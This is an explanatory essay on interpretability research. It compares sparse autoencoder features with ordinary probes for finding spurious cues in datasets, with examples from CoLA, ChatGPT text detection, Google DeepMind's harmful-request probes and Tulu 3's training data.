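CoLA is a standard collection of English sentences, each labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seems to be active on ungrammatical text and predicts CoLA's labels with an AUC of 0.76. They read the sentences that activated the feature but were labeled grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

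To estimate how common such mistakes are, they had three language models judge the grammar of 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote differed from CoLA's labels on 25% of them, compared with 13% in an earlier check by native speakers. The vote is probably too strict. The models called "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", one of the feature's five strongest examples, ungrammatical, although it is literary but correct English.

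Kantamneni and colleagues then trained an ordinary probe, a logistic regression on the raw activations, and listed the sentences labeled grammatical in CoLA that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The top five include "In front of them happen" and "Susan hopes herself to sleep", and all five look ungrammatical. In this small sample, the ordinary probe's list had fewer false alarms than the feature's, and making it required no autoencoder or feature labels.

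On the sentences where the vote disagreed with CoLA, the feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which in turn was much more accurate than the ordinary probe. But this subset favors any classifier that fits CoLA badly. A classifier that reproduced CoLA's answers exactly would get 0% there, and a coin flip would get 50%. On all the sentences together, the three classifiers were about as accurate as CoLA's own answers, at roughly 75%, so the feature's advantage on the disputed sentences comes with lower accuracy on the rest. For example, to reach 75% overall, a classifier that gets 50% of the disputed quarter right must get 83% of the other sentences right, while one that gets 20% of the disputed quarter right must get 93%.

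### Full stops in ChatGPT's texts

The second fault was in the dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, where a punctuation feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop. To see whether an ordinary probe would have revealed this, they ran one over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and averaged its score for each token that occurred at least ten times. The punctuation was easy to notice, since six of the ten highest-scoring tokens contained a full stop, often next to a quotation mark or bracket. The other four included the letter Q and the marker that opens each text.

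An even simpler check is to count how often each character ends a text in each class. This needs no language model, and it is an obvious thing to try when a probe reads only the last token.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues already knew about the full stops when they tried the ordinary probe. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, two of them, Subhash and Josh, write that they had thought only features could reveal such a fault and were surprised when the token check worked too. They still found features considerably easier to use, because Neuronpedia already provides tools for looking them up. A fair comparison would give one group the list of features and another the ordinary probe, without telling either group what is wrong with the data.

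### Separating several cues

Subhash and Josh expect the token check to fail on some datasets, for example if the accidental cue is only the second or third most important. An ordinary probe gives each token a single score that combines all the cues. Suppose a full stop raises the score by 6, a British spelling by 2, and nothing else by more than 1. Every token with a full stop will score higher than every British spelling, so the top of the list will show only tokens with full stops.

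Removing cues one at a time can get around this. If one deletes the final punctuation from every text and retrains the probe, the British spellings should come to the top. This takes several rounds, while a list of features may show both cues at once. But the list can also miss a cue if the autoencoder has no feature for it or spreads it over many features with small weights.

Karvonen and colleagues' method can rank features for a probe on raw activations, so getting a list doesn't require replacing a good ordinary probe.

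### Accuracy on 113 datasets

A probe trained on features is usually somewhat less accurate than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues measured this by imitating a researcher who must choose among several methods. For each of their 113 datasets, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They picked the one with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. Then they repeated the choice with probes on features added to the options.

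With plenty of balanced training data, a probe on features was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding them also didn't improve the average when there were as few as two training examples, or when one class made up 5% of the data.

In two other conditions, the validation data would have been a poor guide, so the study compared a probe on features directly with logistic regression. The probe on features did no better on average when up to half of the target labels were flipped at random, and it often did worse on the eight shifted test sets.

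Subhash and Josh write that features at first seemed to do best on some very noisy datasets, but this was because they had picked the best method by its test score. When they picked by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better.

These results weaken the case for using a probe on features as the final classifier. They are about accuracy, so they don't show that the list is useless for debugging.

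### Google DeepMind's report

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar test data, but it was distinctly worse on a shifted test set. An ordinary probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the shifted set. The researchers had expected features to help most on shifted data, since a probe that uses only a few concepts should be less likely to pick up minor shortcuts.

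Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards useful information. Smith and colleagues found that a probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation did worse than one trained on the activation itself, by only 0.0018 on ordinary test data but by 0.048 on shifted data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the gap on shifted data to 0.039. Someone who tested only on ordinary data would have concluded that the discarded information hardly mattered.

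Features still helped find problems in the data. In an early version of the project, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless requests came from the Alpaca dataset, which included questions, while the harmful ones came from HarmBench and were all instructions. Smith and colleagues also found other formatting differences, such as texts ending in brackets, and removed them before the main experiments.

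The researchers doubt that an ordinary probe alone would have led them to the question marks, but they think that with more time they could plausibly have found the faults without using features. Counting the punctuation in each class would have been enough, but someone would have had to think of doing it.

The ordinary probe also benefited from the cleaning, so its AUC of 0.999 doesn't show how well it would have done on the original training data. The most successful approach in this project was therefore to use features to find faults in the data, then train an ordinary probe on the repaired version.

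None of these discoveries started with a surprising weight in a probe on many features. Kantamneni and colleagues scored each feature on its own, and Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated the two classes. Bricken and colleagues did find their academic-formatting feature by inspecting a fitted classifier, but comparing how often it was active in each class would also have pointed to it.

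### Marks's reply

Marks, first author on the SHIFT paper, replied on LessWrong to Google DeepMind's report. He argued that probes restricted to a few features don't test whether an autoencoder finds clear concepts, because even a perfect autoencoder might not make such probes generalize better. He thinks they instead test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. In his view, a fair test lets a person choose which features the probe may use, based on their understanding of those features.

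Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if ordinary probes can do it and autoencoder features can't. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

The kind of test Marks wants has given mixed results. SHIFT removed a gender shortcut, but so did deleting gendered words. Pruning features by their labels brought only small gains. Smith and colleagues note that cleaning their data had in effect already excluded spurious features.

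Marks isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering shortcuts. He is more impressed that SHIFT lets a person who already knows about a shortcut remove it without data that separate it from the intended signal. Because deleting words worked, he became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cases, but he still thinks few other methods could even attempt the task. Another commenter doubted that SHIFT would be needed often, because people could put the effort into collecting the missing data instead of into interpretability.

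### How well other people read such lists

So far, the people reading the features were the researchers who had trained the probes. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested untrained online workers. They started with an image classifier whose last layer combines 2,048 of the network's own features for each class, without a sparse autoencoder. Refitting that layer with an elastic net left only 20 to 30 features per class and lowered accuracy only slightly.

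The workers saw pictures illustrating five features that the classifier used for one class, along with the features' weights. Without being told the class, they had to pick which of three images matched it best according to the classifier. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original one. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Part of this difference probably arises because five features are a large part of a layer that uses about 20, but a tiny part of one that uses 2,048. The task also measured whether people could predict the classifier's choices, not whether they noticed a fault. A worker who saw pictures of snow might correctly predict that the classifier would choose a snowy image without realizing that snow was a bad way to recognize a husky.

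In a second study, workers looked at images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They said whether the images shared a pattern and, if so, whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer. This task is closer to debugging, but the workers were asked about the surroundings, while someone reading a probe's list has to think of that possibility unprompted.

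Wong and colleagues also found a fault in a language model that other researchers had already retrained to reduce a bias. The original model classified online comments as toxic partly because they mentioned groups such as religions or nationalities. Wong and colleagues gave the retrained model a sparse last layer and made word clouds of what activated each feature. Words about identity made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted *against* toxicity, so the retraining seemed to have reversed the bias.

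When "christianity" was added to the end of toxic sentences, the model with the sparse layer changed its answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The retrained model with its original layer did so 62.2% of the time, even though the problem was much less visible in that layer. A list made from one classifier can therefore reveal a fault in another that uses the same features.

However, the changes in score could be small. In one published example, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, just crossing the cutoff of 0.5. The researchers also already knew that identity words had caused trouble, so adding such words to test sentences would have been a natural check even without the list.

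### Shortcuts with plausible labels

The word clouds revealed the reversed bias because most people would agree that mentioning a religion doesn't make an insult less toxic. A shortcut is harder to notice when its label sounds reasonable. If the question-mark feature were labeled "questions asking for information", a reader could easily accept it as a sign of a harmless request and never find out that the harmful examples contained no questions.

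One of the features that Kantamneni and colleagues list as clever may be an example. It is labeled "references to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations" and detects fake news with an AUC of 0.968. The label alone gives no reason for suspicion, but by the formula for the highest possible AUC, the feature must be active on the last token of about 94% of the articles in one class. It seems unlikely that nearly every fake article is about conspiracies, so the feature may respond instead to a style of writing or to the way that one source ends its articles.

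Checking only the odd entries can miss most of the shortcuts. Suppose 10 of the 82 entries look odd and 72 look sensible, and that 30% of the odd ones and 5% of the sensible ones are shortcuts. On average, the odd entries will then contain 3 shortcuts and the sensible ones 3.6. A reader who checked all 10 odd entries and found three shortcuts would have good reason to think the method worked, but would have missed more than half of the shortcuts in the list.

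It would be better to choose some entries by how much they contribute to the gap between the class averages, whatever their labels. A plausible feature that accounts for a third of the gap deserves more attention than an absurd one that accounts for 1%. Checking a few of the remaining plausible entries at random would also give a rough idea of how many shortcuts are left.

### Searching training data without a probe

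Finding faults in a dataset may not require a probe. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) released a toolkit that uses features to describe texts directly. The toolkit runs each text through a language model and records every feature's highest activation in that text. It can then search for pairs of features that often occur together even though their labels have little in common.

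The strength of a pair is its normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log(p₁₂ / (p₁ × p₂)) / (−log p₁₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts in which each feature is active, and p₁₂ is the share in which both are. The NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each is active in 1% of the texts and both are active in 0.5%, it is about 0.74. In one search, Jiang and colleagues kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2. The second condition removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

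A test of the method mixed ten generated texts with unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the combinations. A language model that read the texts and listed up to ten correlations found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

They then searched 10,000 examples from the instruction-tuning data for Tulu 3, an open language model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the responses, because many answers to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language model they used for comparison didn't find this pattern.

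Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and used it especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It sometimes used it even for coding problems, while the Llama model that Jiang and colleagues tested alongside it never did. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the training data, and it is unclear whether Tulu's developers wanted it to carry over.

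This is better evidence for features than the two faults that an ordinary probe also revealed, because here the alternative method failed. But that method was a language model reading texts in large batches. Counting phrases that recur across the responses would probably also have found "I hope it is correct", because the wording is so regular. Counting would not have shown that problems that have several parts or involve a character trigger the phrase, but a researcher could have investigated that afterwards.

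Jiang and colleagues report that features need 2 to 8 times fewer tokens than language models. They measured this on a different task, finding differences between datasets, with two ways of using a language model:

| Comparison | Features | Language model, summarizing | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models' responses | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model and its base | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
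| Responses with and without an added prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The toolkit saved the most when comparing several models, because it can reuse each text's features, while the language model has to reread the responses for every comparison. The correlation search may save less, since a person still has to read the results. The autoencoder's 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that sorting through the candidates takes some manual effort.
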